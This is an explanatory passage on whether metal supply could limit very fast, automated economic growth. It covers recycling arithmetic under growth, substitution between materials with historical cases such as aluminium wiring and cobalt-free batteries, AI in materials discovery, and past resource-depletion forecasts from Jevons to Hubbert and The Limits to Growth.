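Suppose that demand for a metal grows at a continuous rate g, every product lasts L years, and recyclers recover a fraction p of the metal in worn-out products. If demand today is D, then L years ago it was D × e^(−gL). The products made then are wearing out now, so they return p × D × e^(−gL). Dividing by D gives the share of today's demand that old products can meet:

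scrap share = p × e^(−gL)

The table shows this share when recyclers recover everything (p = 1).

| Product life | 3 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 74% | 50% |
| 5 years | 86% | 22% | 3% |
| 10 years | 74% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 25 years | 47% | 0.06% | 0.000003% |

A life of 25 years is a reasonable guess for copper products. Between 2009 and 2018 recyclers recovered 40 percent of the copper in worn-out products, according to the International Copper Association (2022). At 3 percent growth, the formula then predicts that old products would meet 19 percent of demand. They actually met about 16 percent.

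The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because some products fail early, and under fast growth these supply most of the scrap. If about 4 percent of products failed each year regardless of age, the average life would still be 25 years, but recovering all the scrap would meet 12 percent of demand at 30 percent growth and 5 percent with yearly doubling. Real lifetimes probably lie between this case and the formula's, so scrap would still be a minor source.

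Grosse (2010), in *Is recycling “part of the solution”?*, derived the same relation and used it to correct a common intuition. If recycling meets 80 percent of demand, mines have to supply only a fifth, so a deposit that would have lasted 100 years should last 500. But if demand grows 3 percent a year and products last seven years, recovering 80 percent of the metal makes the deposit last only 135 years. Recycling cuts mining by a fixed proportion, after which mining grows as fast as demand does. It reaches every level it would have reached without recycling, only later. If s is the scrap share, the delay is

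d = −ln(1 − s) / g

If every product lasts 25 years and all its material is recovered, recycling delays the date at which raw material extraction reaches a given level by 21 years at 3 percent growth, 16 hours at 30 percent and just over one second when output doubles every year. If products instead fail at random ages averaging 25 years, the delay with yearly doubling is still only about a month.

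### Recovery rate and recycled share

The recovery rate, p in the formula, is the fraction of the metal in worn-out products that recyclers turn back into usable metal. The recycled share is the fraction of total supply that comes from scrap. People often confuse the two, but they can differ greatly.

| Metal | Recovery rate | Recycled share of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Steel (2019) | 85% | 33% |
| Aluminium (2020 and 2023) | 76% | 26% |
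| Copper (2009–2018) | 40% | 32% |
| Lithium (2023 and 2025) | 20% | about 3% |

The steel figures cover the 30 largest steel-producing countries and come from *Global stagnation and regional variations in steel recycling* (Watari, Fishman and colleagues, 2025). The aluminium recovery rate is from the International Aluminium Institute, and the aluminium share and the lithium recovery rate are from the IEA's *Recycling can bring multiple benefits*. The lithium share is a rough estimate. The trade magazine Resource Recycling (2026) reported that the IEA expects recycled lithium to reach 250,000 tonnes in 2050, 25 times the present amount. This implies that recyclers now produce about 10,000 tonnes, compared with 290,000 from mines.

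The recycled shares and the recovery rates for aluminium and lithium include factory scrap, such as the offcuts left when a plant stamps parts out of a sheet. Factory scrap returns within weeks, so it keeps pace with production at any growth rate, but it adds nothing to the metal available for products because it came from the same year's supply. About half of the world's recycled copper is factory scrap. In the United States, scrap provided about 30 percent of the copper supply in 2025, but Flanagan estimates that only 160,000 tonnes came from old products, while 760,000 tonnes came from factories.

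Copper's recycled share also depends on whether it includes scrap that factories melt directly into new products. The IEA put the share at 33 percent in 2023 with this scrap and 17 percent without it. The agency's 2026 outlook puts the share without this scrap at about 10 percent, according to Resource Recycling.

Most recycled rare earths come from factory scrap, and recyclers collect less than 15 percent of old magnets. Many minor metals have also had low recycling rates. *Recycling Rates of Metals*, a 2011 report from the UN-backed International Resource Panel, found recovery rates below 1 percent for 34 of about 60 metals.

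The two measures can cause much confusion about battery recycling. An editorial in a leading scientific journal put the recycling rate of lithium-ion batteries at 5 percent. According to Sustainability by Numbers' *What share of lithium-ion batteries are recycled?*, the figure came from a 2016 Friends of the Earth report that compared batteries collected in the European Union with new batteries sold. *The Battery Mineral Loop* (2024), from the US clean-energy institute RMI, states that most lithium-ion batteries already get recycled. Both could be right, because if sales grow 25 percent a year and batteries last ten years, collecting half of the dead batteries yields an amount equal to about 5 percent of new sales.

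A high recycled share doesn't prove that a country recycles well either. Thailand makes 96 percent of its steel from scrap, the highest share among the 30 countries, but it imports scrap, which the world as a whole cannot do, and buys nearly all its sheet steel from abroad.

### Why better collection doesn't fix this

Recovering all the copper in old products instead of 40 percent would multiply the supply of old scrap by 2.5. At 3 percent growth, demand takes about 30 years to grow that much, so the improvement would be valuable. If demand doubles every year, it grows that much in 16 months. Even perfect collection would then make up for only 16 months of the 25-year delay before copper in products becomes scrap.

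Steel has already shown a mild form of this effect. Between 2000 and 2019, its recycled share fell from 35 to 33 percent even though its recovery rate rose from 65 to 85 percent. Watari and colleagues attribute this to the growing amount of steel in use. In 2019, 2.8 times as much steel went into new products as came out of old ones, so even perfect recovery would have met only 36 percent of demand. Better recovery would add little scrap from some of the largest uses. In the United States, recyclers recover nearly all the steel in cars and 97 percent of the structural steel in buildings, though only 62 percent of the steel in containers, according to *Iron and Steel Scrap* (Tuck, 2026).

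Copper's recycled share fell from 37 to 33 percent between 2015 and 2023, and nickel's fell from 35 to 31 percent. Aluminium's rose from 24 to 26 percent, which the IEA credits to well-established waste programmes and supportive rules. So when demand grows slowly, better recycling can still raise the recycled share slightly.

China's building boom is a closer example of fast growth. Chinese steel output grew by nearly 22 percent a year between 2003 and 2007. The recycled share fell from 23 percent in 2000 to 20 percent in 2004, partly because the steel then wearing out dated from before the boom. Grosse calculated that if growth had continued at 22 percent, recovering 80 percent of the steel from products lasting 17 years would have meant that iron ore use reached any given level seven weeks later than without recycling.

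### Dismantling what already exists

If growth suddenly sped up, the supply of scrap would keep rising by a few percent a year, as products from the decades of slow growth wore out. But if demand for copper doubled every year, the share met by old products would fall from 16 percent to 0.6 percent within five years. Robots could supply more scrap by dismantling things that still work.

Copper in use counts as a reserve only if its owners would give it up, although *Copper Recycling*, from the intergovernmental International Copper Study Group, calls it "a legitimate part of world copper reserves". The International Copper Association says about two-thirds of the copper produced in the past century is still in use. Applying that share to the roughly 800 million tonnes mined so far gives 530 million tonnes, or 23 years of present mine output. The association's estimate is 33 years, which looks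 too high even by its own figures.

Taking apart a working power line to build another gains nothing, so the useful copper is what industry could take from consumers. Pipes, cooling systems and roofs take 20 percent of the copper the world uses, appliances and electronics 14 percent, and coins, cookware and other goods 10 percent. If the copper already in use is divided in the same proportions, these products hold about 230 million tonnes. Recyclers now lose 29 percent of the copper they collect, which would leave about 165 million tonnes.

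That would give power systems, transport and the rest of industry about 55 percent more copper than they have now, or 0.6 of a doubling. It is also about as much as mines would produce in the first three years if their output doubled every year. Dismantling needs no exploration or mining permits, so the metal could arrive while companies were still building mines. But the owners would want replacements for their pipes and refrigerators, and those would have to be made of something other than copper.

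This gain comes only once, and it matters less as the economy grows. If mining doubled every year until it had used up all known and undiscovered deposits, melting down all 530 million tonnes at the end would extend that growth by about seven weeks.

### Products that last a year

Recycling would supply much more of the metal if products had shorter lives. Aluminium packaging comes back within weeks, according to Dierk Raabe's *'Dirty' Aluminium Alloys*. Recyclers recover about 75 percent of drink cans worldwide, according to Castings SA's *Global aluminium can recycling reaches 75%*. At that rate, if cans take two months to come back, old cans could supply two-thirds of the metal for new ones even with can production doubling every year.

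Machines could be short-lived too. In an economy that doubled every year, machines more than five years old would make up only 3 percent of the total even if none wore out, so making them last for decades would be of little use. Engineers might prefer lighter, cheaper designs that last about a year. Solar panels are a likely candidate for such designs.

If the economy doubles every year, scrapped machines that lasted one year supply half the metal needed for new ones, because twice as many are being built by then. If collecting, melting and reshaping the metal took another three months, the share would fall to 42 percent. The table shows how much metal mines would have to supply for each tonne added to the stock in use, assuming yearly doubling and no recycling delay.

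| Product life | Scrap share with perfect recovery | Mined metal, no recycling | Mined metal, 80% recovery | Mined metal, perfect recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 2.00 tonnes | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 25% | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 years | 3% | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 25 years | practically zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shorter machine lives therefore don't reduce mining, even though scrap supplies a high share of the metal. An economy that replaced its machines every year would need twice as much metal for new machines as one with durable machines, and recycling could at most supply the extra. Without recycling, a one-year machine would save mined metal only if it contained less than half as much metal as a durable one. With 80 percent recovery, it would have to contain less than five-sixths as much. Remelting metal also takes energy, though far less than mining it. Recycling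 copper uses 85 percent less energy than producing it from ore, according to the International Copper Association's *Circular Economy*.

### When growth stops

If demand stopped growing and stayed at its final level, the share of it met by scrap would rise to p after one product lifetime. If demand had been doubling every year, most of that rise would come in the last few years. With 25-year products and perfect recovery, scrap would meet less than 1 percent of demand for the first 18 years, half after 24 years and all of it after 25. If the economy instead stopped adding machines, it would need very little metal until the last and largest generation of machines wore out, and those machines would provide most of the metal for their replacements.

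In the 1980s, demand for lead grew by only about 0.7 percent a year, and a recovery rate of around 45 percent was enough to stop lead mining from growing. When demand growth later rose to 3.4 percent, mining began to grow again, as fast as demand, even though the recovery rate was rising toward 64 percent. Grosse concludes that recycling does little to conserve a metal unless growth in its use falls below 1 percent a year. That threshold depends on how long a delay seems worthwhile, since the formula's result changes smoothly with the growth rate.

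Steel may now be starting such a change. World demand has shrunk for four years in a row, by an estimated 2.6 percent in 2025, according to the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects*. Scrap's share of steelmaking rose that year, according to EUWID's *Scrap use in global steel production rises in 2025*. China used 8.3 percent more scrap while making 4.4 percent less steel, the trade site SteelOrbis reported in *BIR*. Chinese scrap use rose partly because steelmakers there are using more electric furnaces, which can run mainly on scrap.

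Forecasts of how much battery metal recycling will supply differ mainly in how soon demand levels off. RMI thinks recycling could meet virtually all demand before 2050 if better battery chemistry and higher energy density reduce the metal needed. The IEA expects recycled batteries to meet only 20 to 30 percent of lithium, nickel and cobalt demand by 2050, assuming governments meet their climate pledges.

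Collecting scrap matters most once growth has ended. Suppose an economy had 5 billion tonnes of copper in use, close to all that geologists expect to find, and 4 percent of it wore out each year. At today's 40 percent recovery rate, the economy would lose 120 million tonnes a year, five times what mines now produce, while a 95 percent rate would reduce the loss to 10 million tonnes.

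## Replacing one material with another

An economy that outgrew its supply of a metal, and got little back from recycling, would have to use something else. Engineers can swap one element for another, such as aluminium for copper in a cable. They can also change the design. For example, doubling a power line's voltage halves the current, so the line can deliver the same power with the same losses using a quarter of the metal. Or they can provide the service in another way, such as building a factory next to its power station so it needs no long power line.

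### When a shortage stops growth

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If copper becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to other inputs and producers cut their use of it by half a percent relative to those inputs, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, producers use the inputs in fixed proportions whatever their prices.

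A simple production function shows why the value 1 matters so much. Let R be the yearly supply of a scarce material and K all other inputs, both set to 1 today. Output is

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here ε is the elasticity and 1 − a is the scarce material's share of income today. Suppose K grows while R stays at 1. If ε is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling. If ε is above 1, the K term keeps growing and the scarce material hardly matters. If ε is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × R^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and output keeps rising but more slowly than K. The table assumes that the material's share of income starts at 5 percent.

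| Other inputs (today = 1) | Output, ε = 0.5 | Material's share of income, ε = 0.5 | Output, ε = 1 | Output, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 17 | 84% | 79 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 710 | 910 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If a material's supply stays fixed, output can grow at most by a factor of (1/s)^(ε/(1−ε)), where s is the material's share of GDP today and ε is the elasticity of substitution. With a 5 percent share, that allows 1.1 doublings at an elasticity of 0.2, 4.3 at 0.5 and 17 at 0.8. The copper the world uses in a year costs about 0.3 percent of world GDP. If its supply never grew again, the economy could still double about twice at an elasticity of 0.2 and about eight times at 0.5. An economy consisting mainly of machinery would spend a larger share on copper and reach its limit sooner.

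Trammell and Korinek (2023) agree in their review of growth theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that a fixed input with an elasticity of substitution below one would eventually hold back even a fully automated economy. They doubt that this will happen soon, because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and the share isn't clearly rising. They also note that sunlight delivers energy to the ground at over 5,000 times the rate at which people use energy, and that ordinary rock contains rare earths.

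The small share is weak evidence about very fast growth. Demand for most materials has grown a few percent a year and supply has roughly kept up, so little pushed the share up. In the table, the share rises from 5 to 34 percent once other inputs have grown tenfold, which takes a little over three years if they double every year.

Trammell and Korinek also think it is too optimistic to assume that resources don't slow growth, so they use an elasticity of one in their own model. The steady growth rate is then the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed input's share. With a 5 percent share, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so technology must improve by about 3.5 percent a year for output to double every year. Without technological progress, growth would gradually stop.

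Real elasticities differ between uses and usually rise with time, because a company that can't redesign its product this month may be able to within ten years. An economy that doubles yearly grows a thousandfold in those ten years, so the speed of past switches matters as much as whether they succeeded.

### Aluminium in power lines

Aluminium has 61 percent of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. But copper is 3.3 times as dense, so the thicker aluminium wire weighs only half as much as the copper one. By mid-2026 copper cost about 4.2 times as much per tonne as aluminium, according to Reuters' *Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium*, so the metal in an aluminium wire cost about an eighth as much as the metal in an equivalent copper wire.

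The extra thickness of aluminium wire does little harm in open air. But in a motor, the windings have to fit into slots in a steel core, so thicker windings need a bigger core. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are therefore about 1.3 times larger and heavier for the same output.

Utilities built their first lines with copper in the early 1880s. The first aluminium line opened in California in 1895, according to *types of transmission conductors* (2011), a short history on an engineering blog. Aluminium's lightness allowed longer spans between towers, and in 1907 manufacturers introduced a cable with aluminium strands around a steel core to add the strength the metal lacked. A financial crisis that year sped up the switch to aluminium by exposing how unstable copper prices were, according to Energy Central's *The Evolution of Overhead Conductors*.

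By the 1920s, a quarter of a century after the first aluminium line, the new cable was the usual choice for rural lines in America. It still makes up most of the US grid, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Conductor Scan Report* (2023). In China, over 90 percent of new overhead lines use aluminium, according to Mysteel's *Aluminum-for-copper substitution as structural shift rather than turning point* (2026).

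### Aluminium in houses, cars and air conditioners

In the mid-1960s a copper shortage led US builders to wire ordinary household circuits with aluminium, which they had previously used only for heavy appliances such as stoves. The switch took a few years, and although the wire carried current well, the joints failed. Aluminium grows an insulating layer of oxide and slowly deforms under the pressure of a screw, so a connection can loosen, gain resistance and overheat.

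The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) commissioned a survey of houses built before 1972. According to CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), houses with aluminium wiring were 55 times as likely as those without it to have a dangerous outlet connection, meaning one with sparks, charring or cover screws at 149°C or more. In 1974 an overheated connection caused a fire that killed two people in New York State. The CPSC sued 26 manufacturers and estimated in testimony to Congress that up to 2 million homes had dangerous conditions.

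The fatal fire came nine years after the first of these houses was built. If an economy doubled every year, a fault that took nine years to appear could by then be in about 500 times as many products as at the start. Tests that heat and cool a joint thousands of times would reveal some faults sooner, but only if someone thought to test the joints.

Carmakers were slower and more careful about replacing copper with aluminium. In *法拉利、宝马相继入局！汽车行业掀起“铝代铜”热潮* (孙, 2026), a manager at TE Connectivity, which sells connectors for aluminium wiring, said the industry had explored the switch for 20 years. Deformation, breakage, corrosion where aluminium touches copper, and the cost of new production lines held it back. He also warned that cheap versions can pass short tests and then fail on the road. BMW first used aluminium conductors in 2011, Tesla adopted them for wiring in 2019 and Ferrari followed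 in 2025, according to Reuters.

Companies start to consider aluminium when copper costs 3.5 to 4 times as much. An aluminium wire would need only half as much metal by weight even if the two prices were equal, so retooling and redesign must cost a great deal. The ratio has been above that threshold in 2026, but change is still gradual:

- Prysmian, the largest cable maker, uses 40 percent aluminium by weight, up three percentage points in five years. Since a kilogram of aluminium does the work of two kilograms of copper, it already provides more than half of the conducting capacity.
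- Aluminium heat exchangers account for less than 10 percent of Chinese air conditioners, compared with 40 to 50 percent among US and Japanese manufacturers. Mysteel expects 50 to 60 percent in China by 2035.
- Across all uses, the bank JPMorgan estimates that aluminium could replace about 2 percent of world copper demand in 2026 and 6 percent by 2030, according to AL Circle's *Rising copper prices accelerate shift towards aluminium wiring in automotive industry*.

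Cutting the copper used per unit of industrial output by 6 percent would allow less than a tenth of an extra doubling of output before the copper in the ground ran out. A 90 percent cut would add 3.3 doublings, more than the 2.8 that known and undiscovered deposits allow at today's rate of use per unit.

Aluminium supply wouldn't prevent a cut that large. If aluminium could replace copper in every current use, it would take about 14 million tonnes a year, a fifth of what smelters now produce. Making it would use about 210 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than 1 percent of the world total. But aluminium can also become too expensive. After US tariffs of 50 percent pushed the domestic price to a record, some buyers looked at steel and plastic instead, according to S&P Global's *North American aluminum leaders eyeing substitution trends amid record prices* (2026).

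### Batteries without cobalt or lithium

Most early electric-car batteries had positive electrodes containing cobalt, usually with nickel. In 1997 John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described an alternative, lithium iron phosphate, that contains neither. It conducts electricity poorly, so researchers spent years working on carbon coatings and finer particles before companies could sell batteries that used it. These batteries store a fifth to a third less energy per kilogram but cost less, last longer and are less likely to catch fire. Chinese manufacturers later recovered some of the lost range by packing cells more tightly.

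Lithium iron phosphate batteries grew from less than a fifth of the electric-car battery market in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. Based on figures from the International Energy Agency, the market grew about sixfold in that time, so output of these batteries rose roughly 15-fold, close to doubling every year. After a slow start, the substitute grew as fast as an industrial explosion would require, though from a small base and with human workers.

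Sodium-ion batteries replace the lithium as well. They can use aluminium foil where lithium-ion cells need copper, because sodium doesn't form an alloy with aluminium. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, presented its first sodium-ion cell in 2021 and a better one in 2025. The newer cell stores 175 watt-hours per kilogram, about as much as an ordinary lithium iron phosphate cell. The company scheduled large-scale use in cars and grid storage for 2026.

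In 2025 output of sodium-ion batteries was less than 1 percent of lithium-ion output, so it would have to double about seven times to match that year's lithium-ion production. Cheap lithium has been the main obstacle. Companies rushed into sodium when lithium prices soared in 2022, but lost much of their reason to switch when prices collapsed. Natron, an American sodium-ion company, closed in 2025.

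### Copper for silver in solar cells

Thin silver lines collect the current in most solar cells. At about 10 milligrams of silver per watt, 100 terawatts of solar panels would need a million tonnes, or around 40 years of the world's mine output. Copper conducts only about 6 percent less well than silver, but it spoils a cell if it seeps into the silicon, and it oxidises when heated in air. Manufacturers therefore must add a barrier layer and plate the copper on top, which takes extra equipment.

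The American company SunPower was selling solar cells with plated copper instead of silver in the 2000s. Most competitors kept silver but used less of it in each cell. In January 2026, after the silver price had more than doubled in a year, the large Chinese manufacturer LONGi planned to begin mass production with cheaper metals that spring. A workable substitute had existed for about twenty years, so the delay reflects the price of silver more than technical difficulty.

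### Motors without rare earths

The strong magnets in today's robots began as a substitute for magnets containing cobalt, which were then the best available. In the late 1970s, fighting in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cut the supply of cobalt. *On the materials basis of modern society*, by Graedel, Harper and colleagues, recounts how researchers at General Motors and elsewhere responded by developing excellent magnets without it. General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo announced these neodymium-iron-boron magnets in 1983. The new magnets solved the cobalt problem in about five years but created the present dependence on rare earths.

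Ferrite magnets, which consist mainly of iron oxide, avoid rare earths but are far weaker. According to Alden, a ferrite motor has to be about 30 percent heavier, and is usually bulkier, to produce the same turning force. He thinks this is acceptable in most robot joints but not in hands, where space is tight. Hands hold only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so ferrite could still replace much of the rare-earth magnet material. General Motors used ferrite in one of the two motors of its 2016 Chevrolet Volt, about five years after a surge in rare earth prices.

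Other motors have no permanent magnets. They need current even to hold a joint still, so they suit cars better than robots. Tesla used one in the Model S when sales began in 2012, but chose a permanent-magnet motor for the Model 3 in 2017, partly because it wastes less energy. About a third of battery-electric cars now have motors without neodymium magnets. If all electric cars did, that would free about 30,000 tonnes of magnets a year, enough for 7 to 15 million robots.

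### Ratings for 62 metals

Success stories can mislead, because people remember the substitutes that worked. In a 2015 study, Graedel and colleagues looked at 62 metals and metal-like elements. They listed the uses that make up at least 80 percent of each element's consumption and rated the performance of the best available substitute for each use as exemplary, good, adequate or poor. Molybdenum is a good substitute for tungsten in lamp filaments and tool steel, but the best substitute in cutting tools, tungsten's largest use, is only adequate.

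None of the 62 metals that Graedel and colleagues assessed had exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. For a dozen, the substitutes in the main uses were inadequate or didn't exist. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead had no good substitutes, and dysprosium, rhodium and rhenium also scored badly. The best replacement for a rare earth was often another rare earth, which would probably run short at the same time. Graedel and colleagues conclude that higher prices often fail to produce a substitute.

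That conclusion is sound for direct swaps that keep full performance, but "exemplary" is a high standard. Engineers usually choose the best material for each job, so the second-best will almost certainly be worse. A growing economy only needs a substitute that works well enough at an acceptable cost. Past substitution also lowers the scores. Aluminium replaced copper in overhead power lines long ago, so those lines no longer count as a use of copper, and the uses that remain are those where copper is hardest to replace.

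The ratings mostly leave out changes in design or service. Rhodium, for example, is used mainly to clean car exhaust, which battery-electric cars don't produce. Graedel and colleagues accept that new technologies could overturn their results, but expect such changes to be slow.

### AI and the path from laboratory to factory

To turn an idea for a new material into a product, researchers have to make a sample, measure it, find a cheap way to manufacture it and test how it ages. AI has greatly sped up the search for ideas. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystals with a requested property. A laboratory made one of MatterGen's crystals, and its stiffness came within 20 percent of the target. A chemist later pointed out that the compound had been known since the 1970s and was in MatterGen's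 training data.

Evidence about the later steps is thinner. A widely cited paper by an MIT doctoral student reported that scientists using AI at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials and that more new products followed. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data. The GNoME and MatterGen results don't measure the time from laboratory to factory, so they can't show whether AI has shortened it. Google DeepMind plans to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to make and measure samples faster.

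AI and robots able to run a whole economy could presumably do the research much faster than people did, and try thousands of manufacturing methods at once. Ageing tests are harder to speed up. Heat and heavy use can imitate years of wear in months, but only for kinds of failure that researchers already understand. A fast-growing economy might therefore do better with familiar materials. *Sustainable metals*, an overview of research on cutting emissions from metals, predicts that most scalable solutions will use existing materials in new places.

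### Switching times compared with yearly doubling

| Switch | First use or discovery | Wide use | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium for copper, overhead lines | 1895 | 1920s | Thicker cable with a steel core |
| Aluminium for copper, US house wiring | About 1965 | Within a few years, then abandoned | Fires at joints |
| Aluminium for copper, car wiring | 2011 (BMW) | Still spreading | Thicker wire, difficult joints |
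| Neodymium for cobalt magnets | 1983 | Late 1980s | Weaker when hot |
| Lithium iron phosphate for cobalt cathodes | 1997 | Early 2020s | 20–30% less energy per kilogram |
| Copper for silver, solar cells | 2000s | Starting in 2026 | Extra production steps |

The successful switches took between about five and 25 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years and more than 30-million-fold in 25, so a typical switch would be too slow. But for much of the time those switches took, the old material was still cheap. In an economy very short of copper or silver, companies could immediately start using substitutes that already work, and production of a proven substitute can double every year, as it has for lithium iron phosphate.

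The functions that still lack a good substitute are fairly specialised. They include compact magnets that stay strong when hot, which need dysprosium or terbium, and jet-engine alloys containing rhenium, although General Electric has developed versions with little or none. Stainless steel always needs some chromium, according to *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys*, though adding aluminium and silicon reduces the amount. Chromium ore is plentiful, so this matters less than it would for a rare metal. Copper is hardest to replace where there is little room for thicker wire, such as in the windings of small, powerful motors.

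## Past forecasts that resources would run out

For more than 150 years, people have predicted that a shortage of some fuel or metal would soon end growth. Most of these predictions have been wrong so far because of new deposits, better extraction methods and substitutes, and some people conclude that raw materials won't limit an industrial explosion either.

### Coal, early oil and copper

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that Britain's estimated minable coal would last about a century if use kept growing by about 3.5 percent a year. He did not expect other fuels, imports or better engines to solve the problem. He thought efficient engines would increase total coal use by making steam power cheaper, an effect now known as the Jevons paradox.

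Britain never ran out of coal. Coal output fell as the country switched to oil and gas, and North Sea oil made it a net energy exporter in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Crawford's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*. Later forecasts were proved wrong more quickly. In 1909 the US Geological Survey expected American oil output to reach zero by about 1935, and in 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's copper supply would last barely twenty years.

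### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a much better forecast. American oil output had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) pointed out that no finite resource can support such growth for long. A graph of output over time had to start at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under it had to equal all the oil that companies would ever recover. He estimated that total at 150 billion barrels, allowed that it might be 200 billion, and drew a bell-shaped curve by hand for each. The smaller total gave a peak in about 1965 and the larger one in about 1970.

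Hubbert later based his curves on the logistic equation. Let Q be the oil produced so far, U the total that companies will ever recover and k the growth rate at the start. Yearly output P is then

P = k × Q × (1 − Q / U)

Output peaks when Q reaches half of U. To fit the curve, an analyst plots P/Q against Q for past years. If the equation holds, the points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at U, so past output alone gives an estimate of the total. An analyst who already has an estimate of U can work out k from the equation, and the time left until the peak is

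t = ln(U / Q − 1) / k

By the end of 1955, American companies had produced 53 billion barrels of oil, 2.42 billion of them in that year. If total eventual production is 150 billion barrels, the formulas give a peak in 1964, and if it is 200 billion, they give 1972. Both dates are close to Hubbert's hand-drawn results. Even a total of 400 billion would delay the peak only to about 1991.

American output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and fell to 1.8 billion by 2008, according to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023). Hubbert was less accurate about the amount of oil. Output was almost 20 percent above his forecast in 1970 and 2.3 times his forecast in 2000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. Companies then learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Output passed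 the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.8 billion barrels in 2024. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in total, well above Hubbert's upper figure.

Deming argues that the method was unsound from the start, because Hubbert accepted that output could have several peaks. Illinois, one of Hubbert's examples, had two. Its output declined for about 25 years after the first discoveries, then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940 because geologists had begun to search with seismic instruments. A bell curve also doesn't prove depletion. Output of anthracite coal in Pennsylvania followed one closely, but it fell because demand fell, and much of the coal is still there. These are good objections to using the curve for long-range forecasts. Hubbert got the 1970 peak right for the oil that companies could then recover, but he treated that amount as nearly fixed.

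Other geologists applied the method to the whole world. Campbell and Laherrère (1998), in *The End of Cheap Oil*, predicted that output of conventional oil would start to decline, probably within ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes put the world peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. But the supply of liquid fuels was still growing in 2018, and even Resilience's *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018), which defends the 1998 article as a valuable warning, concedes that the article was too pessimistic. Shale oil doesn't count as conventional, so its growth doesn't strictly refute Campbell and Laherrère's forecast, but fuel made from either kind of oil works equally well in cars.

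### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a bestseller by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered all resources at once. It used a computer model called World3 to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100. The model links population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Growth in the model comes from two feedback loops, in which more people have more children and more factories make more equipment for new factories.

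Other feedbacks eventually reverse this growth. As resources run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them, which leaves less for farming, services and new equipment. Once equipment wears out faster than industry replaces it, output falls, then food production falls and the death rate rises. Delays make the fall steeper. For example, pollution takes about 20 years to cause harm, so industry can grow well past a safe level before the damage slows it.

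In the original World3, resource extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital at first, close to mining's share in Binder's growth model. Extraction's share then rises to 10 percent when half the resources are left and 50 percent when 30 percent are left. This rise is far steeper than Binder expects, so much of the pessimism in World3's resource forecasts comes from this assumption.

The book had twelve scenarios, and later debate has concentrated on four.

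| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse as resources run down |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline as technology costs rise, but no collapse |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, small families and a deliberate limit on industry | Stable population and high living standards |

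In every scenario graph in *The Limits to Growth*, the downturn comes after 2000, as Herrington points out in *Update to limits to growth*. Yet many critics have dismissed the book on the mistaken grounds that it predicted resources would run out by 1990 or 2000. Herrington traces this claim to a 1972 review, and the UN Environment Programme was still repeating it thirty years later. The confusion may come from a table in the book showing how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. It gave 21 years for copper and 20 for oil, but also 48 and 50 years for reserves five times as large.

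Some of the book's actual expectations proved wrong. It considered a population much above 8 billion unlikely without a rise in the death rate. The population passed 8 billion in 2022, and according to Crawford, the death rate is about 40 percent lower than in 1972. He also objects that the model treated better technology as a one-time change instead of continuing progress. In 1973, the economist Robert Solow complained that the model ignored prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and encourage people to find substitutes. The 2004 version partly answers the objection about technology, because its technology scenario assumes progress of 4 percent a year and industrial output still declines this century.

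### Comparing World3 with the data

Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with real data in papers published between 2008 and 2014. He tested three of the four main scenarios, leaving out the one with doubled resources. Of those three, the business-as-usual scenario fitted the data best.

Herrington repeated the test in 2021 with all four scenarios, the 2004 version of the model and ten variables, including population, industrial output and pollution. The comprehensive technology scenario was among the closest fits for seven variables, business as usual 2 for six, business as usual for four and stabilized world for three. These add up to more than ten because she counted every scenario that tied for closest. Both leading scenarios show growth stopping within about a decade of the study, but only business as usual 2 ends in collapse.

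The ties are a serious weakness because the four scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so data up to then can't show which one the world is following. The test is least useful for resources because Herrington measured them as the fraction of fossil fuels remaining. On that scale, the two business-as-usual scenarios have the same curve, even though one starts with twice the resources of the other.

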